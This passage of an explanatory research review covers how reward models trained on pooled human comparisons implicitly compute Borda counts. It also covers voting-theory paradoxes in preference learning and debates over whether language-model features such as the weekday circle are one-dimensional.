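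But no rule can always recover average value from comparisons alone. Suppose response $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it averages 1 and is better than $a$. In another, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it averages −1 and is worse than $a$. Both populations split evenly when raters compare the two responses. The rule therefore has to give the same answer for both populations and gets one of them wrong, however many comparisons it receives.

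Developers have to get the missing information from another source, such as ratings of how strongly people prefer a response or a record of who gave each answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a later proof that pairwise comparisons don't reveal what types of rater a population contains, and that a developer would need rankings of at least three responses. Even a long ranking doesn't show how much a poor student would gain from the top item.

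### The experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem on artificial data, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the options. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. Above 0.8, a hidden coin toss made the value either double the number or zero, so the average was still the number itself. The average value therefore rises smoothly across the whole range, while the Borda count, by its definition, falls from 0.9 to 0.45 where the coin toss begins. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

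They then used a dataset that Anthropic had published in 2022, in which some raters chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, on the helpful labels, the harmless labels, or both. They tested these reward models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe response to each jailbreak with a harmful one and recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

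| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the helpful labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training on the harmless labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary training on both sets of labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (mean and variance), both sets | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional (categorical), both sets | 32.1% | 66.2% |
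| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model trained on harmlessness labels rarely scored the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt above the safe one, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on the combined labels judged helpfulness fairly well but scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda counting, under which a harmful answer's very high ranking on helpfulness offsets its low ranking on harmlessness.

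This result is weaker evidence than the theorem. Almost any way of merging the two sets of labels would give a figure between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent, so 25.1 doesn't single out the Borda count the way the artificial data did. Siththaranjan and colleagues also had to change the dataset to strengthen the effect. Most prompts on the harmless side were originally attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model trained on everything could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To remove this clue, they had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite standard. The experiment was therefore a stress test on deliberately worsened data. It measured what the reward models preferred but did not use them to train a chatbot.

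The remaining rows of the table concern a remedy, distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model outputs a range of possible values for each response. The mean-and-variance version outputs a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and training fits the curves so that

$$p(a,b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the given number. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values. A wide spread should indicate that raters disagree about a response. It doesn't indicate a shortage of data, and unlimited data would not remove it.

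The spread also yields a measure for a whole dataset, the explained variance $r^2$. This is the share of variation in value that comes from differences between responses, with the rest due to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 on helpful labels, 0.77 on harmless labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave their lowest value on the mixed labels. But 0.53 is the result for mixed labels in one version and for harmless labels alone in the other, so the number means little without a cleaner dataset for comparison, which a developer who doesn't suspect that the labels are mixed may not have.

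Both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the standard reward model did when they ranked responses by average value, so producing a range of values didn't by itself make them safer. They became safer when they ranked each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, a risk-averse rule that penalizes any response some raters would strongly dislike. With this rule, the categorical version preferred the harmful response in 13.4 per cent of tests and lost no accuracy on helpfulness.

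Risk aversion suits jailbreaks because a developer wants to heed the raters who object. It would not help the poorer students, because mentioning the grant is worth −1 to most users and leaving it out is worth 0, so judging each answer by the bottom of its range still favours leaving the grant out. The distributional method also learns from comparisons alone, so it too fails on the two populations that split evenly over $a$ and $b$. It can alert a developer to a disagreement, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

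### How much voting theory had said already

A reward model treats its raters' judgments much as the marquis de Condorcet proposed treating votes in 1785, as noisy estimates of a single correct ranking. Voting theory contains both this flawed assumption and the objections to it.

The core of the Borda theorem comes from the statistics of tournaments. If every team plays every other team equally often, a team's average rate of winning is its Borda count, apart from a constant. Statisticians have long known that the Bradley–Terry model ranks teams in such a tournament by their number of wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, written in 2004, calls this a "familiar result". *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a reply to a 1983 article, describes a class of models that give the same ranking. None of this work was about people who disagree, since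 a team's mixed record against a rival does not reflect groups with different preferences.

*A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) examines the statistical assumptions under which various methods find the best ranking from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results about Borda counts, though without hidden context. *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014) tests ranking methods against a list of desirable properties and finds that Bradley–Terry fitting is among the best. An engineer who consulted this work in 2014 might well have been reassured.

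The closest thing to a warning came in 2020, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia. They discussed a study that had asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. They pointed out that the formula describes one person with an imprecise sense of value, and called its use for a whole group a "leap of faith". They gave an example in which $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 3 to 2, while $b$ beats $c$ by 10 to 1. The fitted scores are highest for $b$, at 0.32, followed by 0 for $a$ and −1.26 for $c$. These are nearly the same as the scores for the five raters above.

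To see how common such cases are, they sampled three-option datasets in which the majority has a consistent order. Bradley–Terry fitting departed from that order in 16.6 per cent of them. A short calculation shows that Borda count would depart from it in exactly one in six datasets of this kind. Their simulation had in effect confirmed the Borda theorem three years before Siththaranjan and colleagues published it for reward models.

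Yet Noothigattu and colleagues saw their counterexamples as reasonable trade-offs. They concluded that their results lent support to the systems they had in mind, which allocated kidneys and donated food or made decisions for autonomous vehicles. They also proved that the method respects near-unanimous preferences, and that an extra vote for $a$ over $b$ can only help $a$ and harm $b$. The guarantee about extra votes doesn't prevent lying, because the raters who falsely choose C over B are relying on their votes to harm B. The paper's argument covers reward models for chatbots only because those use the same formula.

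### What the data had shown

Developers knew by 2022 that raters often disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label responses by the same standard as the original raters and found that its labels matched the raters' 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They describe this rate as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters that Bai and colleagues had reported in the 2022 paper that introduced the dataset.

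A figure like that can come from careless raters or from raters with different tastes. Suppose all raters have the same tastes but are careless, and each picks the better response three times in four. Two of them will agree about 63 per cent of the time. Now suppose nobody is careless, but three raters in four have one taste and the fourth has the opposite. Two raters chosen at random will again agree about 63 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the first case and leaves out the second. A developer could tell them apart by showing raters the same pair of responses twice, since careless raters would often contradict themselves and those with firm tastes would not.

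The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, is not much better. In the student-aid example, the reward model predicts 80 per cent of choices correctly, which is the most any model could achieve without knowing who was asking. With the five raters, it predicts 67 per cent correctly when the best possible is 73, and a developer would probably attribute that gap to noise.

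Failures in deployed chatbots were more noticeable. In July 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt showed that many jailbreaks work by setting a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this finding and took their test prompts from the same paper, so the link between the two papers is documented. But competing objectives can cause trouble in several ways, and the theorem was needed to show that pooling labels is one of them.

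On the scoring sheet, the case looks like this:

| Entry | Reward models and raters who disagree |
|---|---|
| First stated | 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues, by argument |
| First derived or shown in a toy model | 2020 for overriding a consistent majority; December 2023 for hidden context in general |
| First measured in the tool on real models | December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 25.1% of harmful responses preferred, in a stress test with partly relabelled data |
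| First acted on | December 2023, the same team, an experimental distributional reward model |
| Transmission | Citation of Rajkumar and Agarwal and of Wei and colleagues; no documented link to Noothigattu and colleagues |
| Specificity | A class of methods that includes the tool |
| Counterfactual | Unclear: jailbreaks were already public, but routine accuracy tests would not have exposed the cause |
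| Gaps in the record | Old results on tournaments that nobody had applied; possible unpublished tests by developers |
| Verdict | Mixed: data revealed the disagreement, and a theorem explained its effect on the scores |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats implicit Borda counting as an established fact about preference learning and cites Siththaranjan and colleagues for it. That seems fair. Voting theorists had the mathematics first, but it would be too generous to say they anticipated the problem, because most of them were judging whether Bradley–Terry fitting was a good way to rank things, and they tended to approve. Even the 2020 paper that named the faulty assumption left readers with a favourable view of the method.

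Crediting the data would be just as misleading. Agreement rates had shown developers that raters differed, but harmless noise could explain those rates, and nothing in them suggests that a response most raters prefer could lose to one that fewer want. Anyone who had read both the 2020 paper and the early work on chatbots could have made the connection about three years before *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) did. Procaccia helped write both papers.

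## Voting-theory predictions and the evidence for them

The Borda theorem describes a reward model that can give each response whatever score fits best. Theorists have since used voting theory to prove that four further problems can occur: reward models that contradict unanimous raters, preferences that form cycles, large losses of average welfare, and scores that shift when someone adds a near copy of a response. The proofs don't show how often these problems occur with real people's preferences, and most of the tests date from 2026.

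### Overruling unanimous raters

A working reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it can't store a separate score for each one. Instead, it converts each response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them. In the simplest design, the score of response $c$ is a weighted sum, $r(c)=\theta\cdot x_c$, where $x_c$ contains the features and training sets the weights $\theta$.

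Ge and colleagues judged this design by two axioms, properties that voting theorists think a good rule should have. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some choice of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, training must produce that ranking. They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar loss functions, can violate both axioms. The first violation is more surprising, because the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality.

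Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example with a single rater and a limit on the size of the weights. For instance, if the rater values a response at half its first feature plus all of its second, and the weights must form a vector of length 1, training settles on weights of about 1.00 for the first feature and 0.06 for the second.

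| Response | Features | Value to the rater | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but B gets the higher score. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in its first feature, so that feature gets nearly all the available weight. Developers don't usually impose this exact limit on weight, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect, because a large score gap increases the training loss whenever some raters prefer the lower-scoring response.

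Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that the problem persists with more flexible scoring functions, both polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Weighted sums regain Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length, but majority consistency can still fail. Their paper, revised in November 2026, consists of proofs.

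The measurements come from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026), which used rankings that Google DeepMind had collected for its Habermas Machine. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. Nasipuri and colleagues used an existing language model to convert each statement into 768 features, then sampled 500 groups at a time and fitted one set of weights to all 2,000 statements in each sample.

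Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.24 per cent of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71 per cent of those on which only a majority agreed. Since it reversed 17.51 per cent of all pairs, about a quarter of the pairs must have been unanimous. An alternative method, which directly penalizes reversed pairs, cut the two rates to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent. Bradley–Terry training therefore failed to find weights that matched nearly all the unanimous judgments, even though such weights existed.

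That supports the prediction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting, which favours a method built to minimise that count. They also stopped the Bradley–Terry optimiser after at most 100 steps, so some reversals may come from an unfinished fit. With 100 groups and only 25 features, both methods reversed about 14 per cent of unanimous pairs, which suggests that the features were the main cause of the reversals in that case. In five of eight runs with fewer features, Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the alternative did. The experiment also kept the features fixed, whereas in commercial reward models they are often trained along with the weights.

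It is debatable whether the higher figure counts as a failure. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is always desirable, because it can require the ranking to change completely when support moves from 49 to 51 per cent. Overruling a unanimous group is harder to defend. Ge and colleagues derived this flaw theoretically more than two years before Nasipuri and colleagues measured it.

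### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No reward model can reproduce it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

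The second result assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random. The draw may favour some rankings over others, within limits. In the simplest case, known as impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Three raters then produce a cycle among three given responses one time in 18. Twenty responses contain 1,140 sets of three, so about 63 of them should form cycles, and finding none would be remarkable.

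Real raters share many opinions. Nearly all of them would rank a correct answer above gibberish, and raters who all have the same ranking produce no cycles. The theorem also concerns only whether a cycle exists somewhere, not how common cycles are or whether they involve responses a chatbot is likely to give. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't reveal a cycle even if people's preferences contain one.

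In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) looked in data for the loss that such inconsistency causes. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each wins two thirds of its comparisons against the next. The Bradley–Terry formula then requires a score gap of 0.69 at each step, or 2.08 around the loop, but the gaps around any loop must add up to zero. Crude features can hide this conflict by making two of the responses look identical, while richer features expose it. Dong and colleagues therefore split a reward model's avoidable loss into the part due to information the features discard and an "agreement cost", which remains because no set of scores fits the information they retain.

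The experiments used ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the number of features increased, the first part fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Other experiments used synthetic data, but the cycles in that data are not evidence about people because the simulated raters' tastes were designed to include a cyclic component.

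The results on real data don't show how common cycles are either. The agreement cost is positive whenever the Bradley–Terry formula fits badly, which can happen even when majority preferences contain no cycle, as with the five raters in the previous section. Researchers could count cycles directly in data like the Habermas Machine rankings, in which several people ranked the same four statements.

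### Distortion

A reward model could satisfy every axiom and still produce a chatbot that serves people poorly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as a ratio:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

Distortion is measured in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had. Each user gives each response a value between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses that user's values to give the probability of choosing one response over another. The formula multiplies the gap between the two values by a number $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes people more likely to choose the response they value more. When one response is worth 1 and the other 0, a user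 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 98 per cent if it is 4.

Gölz and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with Nash learning, which doesn't use scores. Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. In the three-way cycle above, it would give each response a third of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour, and the bounds depend on whether that limit applies.

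| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

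These are approximations for large $\beta$. The exact bound for Nash learning is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and 2.07 when $\beta$ is 4. The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable because their vote shares carry less information about how strongly they feel. When choices are noisy, the probability of choosing a response rises roughly in proportion to how much more the user values it, whereas perfectly reliable choices show only which response the user prefers.

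Gölz and colleagues' results are purely theoretical. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and evaluated the results on other people's ratings. Their method learns which mixture to serve to members of overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They repeated this with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 playing sixteen personas. The figures below are for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

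| Method | Coffee, human ratings | Answers, AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than if everyone had received a coffee at random. These losses were modest, even though the theoretical bound is infinite when users choose with perfect reliability, as the simulated users did. When Brodkey and colleagues made the choices less reliable by setting $\beta$ to 4, Nash learning's figure for the worst-served group was 1.27. This was well below the bound of 2.07, although that bound applies only to the population as a whole.

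The design is part of the reason. Each mixture had to stay close to an equal split, so neither the methods nor the ideal mixture they were compared with could serve one coffee more than about 73 per cent of the time. This left little room for a bad result. The comparison also omitted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has the most alarming bounds, so it didn't test those bounds.

### Near-duplicate responses

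Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and beats C in 55 per cent, while B beats C in 70 per cent. The Borda counts are 0.55 for A and 0.53 for B, so A wins. If an exact copy of C is added and raters choose at random between the two copies, A stays at 0.55, but B rises to 0.575 and wins because it is now compared twice with the opponent it beats most often.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why this could matter for language models, which tend to word the same answer in many ways. The number of copies then depends on how developers sampled the responses, not on what people want. In 2025 Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near copies and proposed a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. With that correction, the two copies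 of C in this example would share the weight of one response, and A would win again.

The correction assumes that raters' choices change only gradually as a response changes, so they are almost indifferent between near copies. It can fail when raters consistently prefer one near copy to another. All five raters in the previous section put C just below B. If C were a slightly worse paraphrase of B, the correction might give A half the weight and B and C a quarter each, and B would still beat A by 0.575 to 0.55. Developers also have to decide what counts as a near copy, since the guarantee holds only for the measure of distance they choose.

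This prediction has the least evidence. Halpern and colleagues support it with theorems and a plausible account of how language models generate text, but not with measurements from a real reward model.

### Whether the paradoxes matter in practice

Even if every proof is correct, the problems they identify may cause little trouble in practice. An and Du note that guarantees of this kind ignore how real data is distributed and can rule out methods that work well on it. Hollender and Kraiczy concede that large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, so there may be few unanimous judgments to overrule. Preference cycles become likely under assumptions that exaggerate disagreement, and the distortions measured to date are well below the worst case.

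But small errors in a reward model can grow during later training. Halpern and colleagues point out that training multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two responses start out equally likely and the worse one scores 0.1 higher, an optimisation strength of 50 makes it about 150 times as likely as the better one. Unanimity may also be common when the "raters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. There, a violation of Pareto optimality could mean rewarding a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

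A worst-case proof can also help developers decide what to check, even if they can't use it to predict how bad the problem will be. Hollender and Kraiczy's results give developers a reason to check whether their comparisons are concentrated in a few directions of feature space. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound implies that collecting more single comparisons from new users won't remove distortion. Halpern and colleagues describe later proofs that two comparisons per rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of rater in a population. Someone who only watched a reward model's accuracy improve with more data would have little reason to collect a second comparison from each rater.

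There appears to be no documented case of a developer changing its training because of these results. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several raters' labels to a single majority vote before fitting the reward model, which replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, but developers did this because they regarded the minority's answers as noise. Majority voting doesn't solve the unanimity problem either, since Ge and colleagues proved that any method that produces a weighted-sum reward model from majority votes alone will sometimes contradict a preference that every rater shares.

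## Features that are not single directions

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has one direction, so anyone who reads the latents one at a time assumes that each feature lies along a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested that assumption on real language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (May 2024) and found features that seem to need at least two dimensions. Their best-known example is a circle that represents the days of the week. The paper started an argument about what "linear" means. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim re-examined the weekday circle in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026) and concluded that it behaves more like seven separate points.

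### Why the week needs two dimensions

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day 51.4 degrees further on. A single direction in that plane gives each day one number, its position along that direction. Along Monday's direction, Monday gets 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday get 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A latent with this direction therefore can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

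Tilting the line slightly gives every day a different number, but a line is still awkward for calendar arithmetic. If a model numbered the days from 1 to 7, going two days forward would mean adding 2 from Monday to Friday and subtracting 5 on Saturday or Sunday. On the circle, it means turning 102.9 degrees from any day. The model needs both coordinates because a turn changes both.

An autoencoder could instead give each day of the week its own latent. The latents would identify the day, but someone reading them as seven separate labels would not learn that Tuesday follows Monday or that the week starts again after Sunday.

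### When two dimensions make one feature

A feature with two coordinates might just be two features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either independent or never active together. Independence means that

$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

so that knowing one part reveals nothing about the other. They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example, and call such a feature separable. Their example of parts that are never active together is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis. They call this a mixture. A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture.

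A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, because if one is 0.62, the other must be 0.78 or −0.78. It isn't a mixture either, because a straight line crosses it at two points at most, so no sizeable share of it can be split off into fewer dimensions.

The definition is harder to apply to seven exact points, one for each day of the week. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the seven, so the set is a mixture under a literal reading. Real activations scatter around each day's point, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two scores. The first measures how much information the coordinates share under the rotation that makes them most independent. The second measures the largest share of the points that fits into a thin strip around a line. They concede that these scores make irreducibility a matter of degree, and possibly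 a subjective one.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues searched for these features with sparse autoencoders, even though the tool is usually interpreted as finding only single directions. Two latents could reconstruct a two-dimensional feature only if both were active most of the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many latents whose directions spread across the plane, each covering a small part of it. Neighbouring latents have similar directions, so grouping latents by direction should collect the ones that share a feature.

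They grouped the latents of autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors using only that group's latents and plotted the result. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days and months.

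Engels and colleagues picked out these circles by eye, then checked their scores. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th for irreducibility, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the two scores differently, the months fell to 105th. The scores support the choice of circles, but the rankings depend on how one combines them. Engels and colleagues also didn't know why they had found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. There may be few of them, or the method may have missed many.

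### Swapping one day for another

A model might contain a circle without using it, so Engels and colleagues tested the models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The questions paired every starting day or month with every step up to a full week or year. They also added Meta's Llama 3 8B to the models they tested.

| Model | Weekday questions answered correctly, out of 49 | Month questions answered correctly, out of 144 |
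|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did no better than chance, so the circles alone prove little. Llama and Mistral did well enough to allow a more direct test, although both failed when the same problem was written as plain arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

In the direct test, the researchers ran a model on a question about Monday up to a chosen layer. They took the activation vector for the word "Monday" and found the plane in which the days came closest to forming a circle. They moved the vector's position in that plane to that of another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions to remove any other trace of Monday. Then they ran the remaining layers and checked whether the model answered as if the question had been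 about Thursday. They made 294 such swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

In early layers, swapping one day's position on the circle for another's changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the second day. The effect disappeared after about layer 15, by which point the models had copied the day to the end of the prompt.

They also repeated the weekday test at layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane that the autoencoder had found. After the swaps, the new answer scored an average of 2.01 logits above the old one. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a gap of that size makes the new answer about seven times as likely as the old. A plane fitted directly to the questions did slightly better, at 2.58. But when they applied both planes two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still produced a gap of 2.32,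 while the fitted plane left the two answers about level. This was a good result for a tool whose latents are usually read as separate features.

The swaps are strong evidence that the plane encodes the day, but weaker evidence that the models compute the sum by rotating around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and others, which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute. According to its title, Llama uses "base-10 addition" instead.

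### What "linear" means

The field's usual methods can find the weekday circle, even though it is called a nonlinear feature. The circle lies in a flat plane, and the model adds the day's position in that plane to everything else in the activation vector. Engels and colleagues found the plane with ordinary linear regression. They called the features nonlinear only because the flat space that contains each one has more than one dimension.

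Chris Olah, who had helped write *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He conceded that the 2022 definition of a linear representation "conflates two importantly different claims". The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that representations add and scale in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the second claim was the one that mattered. He wrote that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if representations didn't add and scale.

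Engels and colleagues agreed. A later version of their paper splits the hypothesis into two claims and disputes only the claim that features are one-dimensional. The published title became *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Readers may find the revised text under its original date of May 2024, but the field settled on this distinction only after the first version came out.

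Olah's version of the hypothesis still rules out some representations, although a sceptic could say that the field saved the hypothesis by changing the definition of "feature". In a discussion of his own essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) called using a vaguer definition to rescue such a hypothesis "a common move". In Olah's version, if lengthening a vector only makes a feature stronger, then every point on a circle must lie on a ray from a common origin, with the angle giving the meaning and the length giving the strength. The circles in GPT-2 fit this pattern. Engels and colleagues found that the radius varied with a separate "intensity" direction, which makes the whole shape more like a cone.

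### Seven spokes

Olah left open when a set of rays counts as one multi-dimensional feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggested looking for continuity. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues reported a similar test on Mistral 7B, in which "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

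Gupta and colleagues measured the size of these shifts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, by having the model read sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock times. If the space between two days represented the hours, midnight would lie about 26 degrees from the centre of each day. The shifts were in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but the largest was 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44.33 and 59.81 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days about as far.

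The model did represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane, which contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's vector halfway along the curve towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted departure time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the vector the same distance along the direction outside the plane that separated early hours from late ones made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it.

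Positions between the days might instead represent doubt about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed on the line of one of the two days. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's line.

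In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were so widely scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days on the circle. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven resulting vectors. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

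Finally, Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and recorded how much the later layers changed. The later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. The stable regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier in 2026, Wurgaft and others had reported that moving around the circle changed a model's output smoothly, but they made the change at a layer close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response there. They think the effects of changes at earlier layers look abrupt because the layers in between amplify some differences and suppress others.

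The evidence from stability is the weakest part of Gupta and colleagues' case. The scores for the weekday names account for much, but not all, of the sevenfold pattern, and the researchers concede that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a state that the model normally occupies. The results on time, doubt and web text don't depend on that assumption.

By Olah's test, these findings weaken the claim that the weekday circle is one multi-dimensional feature. Seven spokes whose lengths represent confidence look a lot like seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. An autoencoder with one latent per spoke would describe them fairly well. A continuous circle would be a bigger problem, because an autoencoder could keep adding latents to cover it more finely without finding anything new. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder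 scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled how continuous features affect the benefit of adding latents.

Much of the original result is unaffected. The days still lie in calendar order in a plane, and swapping one day's position for another's still changes the model's answer. Those swaps moved activations from one day to another, so they didn't depend on the gaps between days having any meaning. Someone who read the seven weekday latents separately would still miss the order, which is visible only in how their directions relate. Weekdays may be an unusually poor test of continuity because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

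### Storing order by size

The ring and the spokes are both consistent with Olah's mathematical sense of "linear". Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that is not, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They studied gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory vector. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order.

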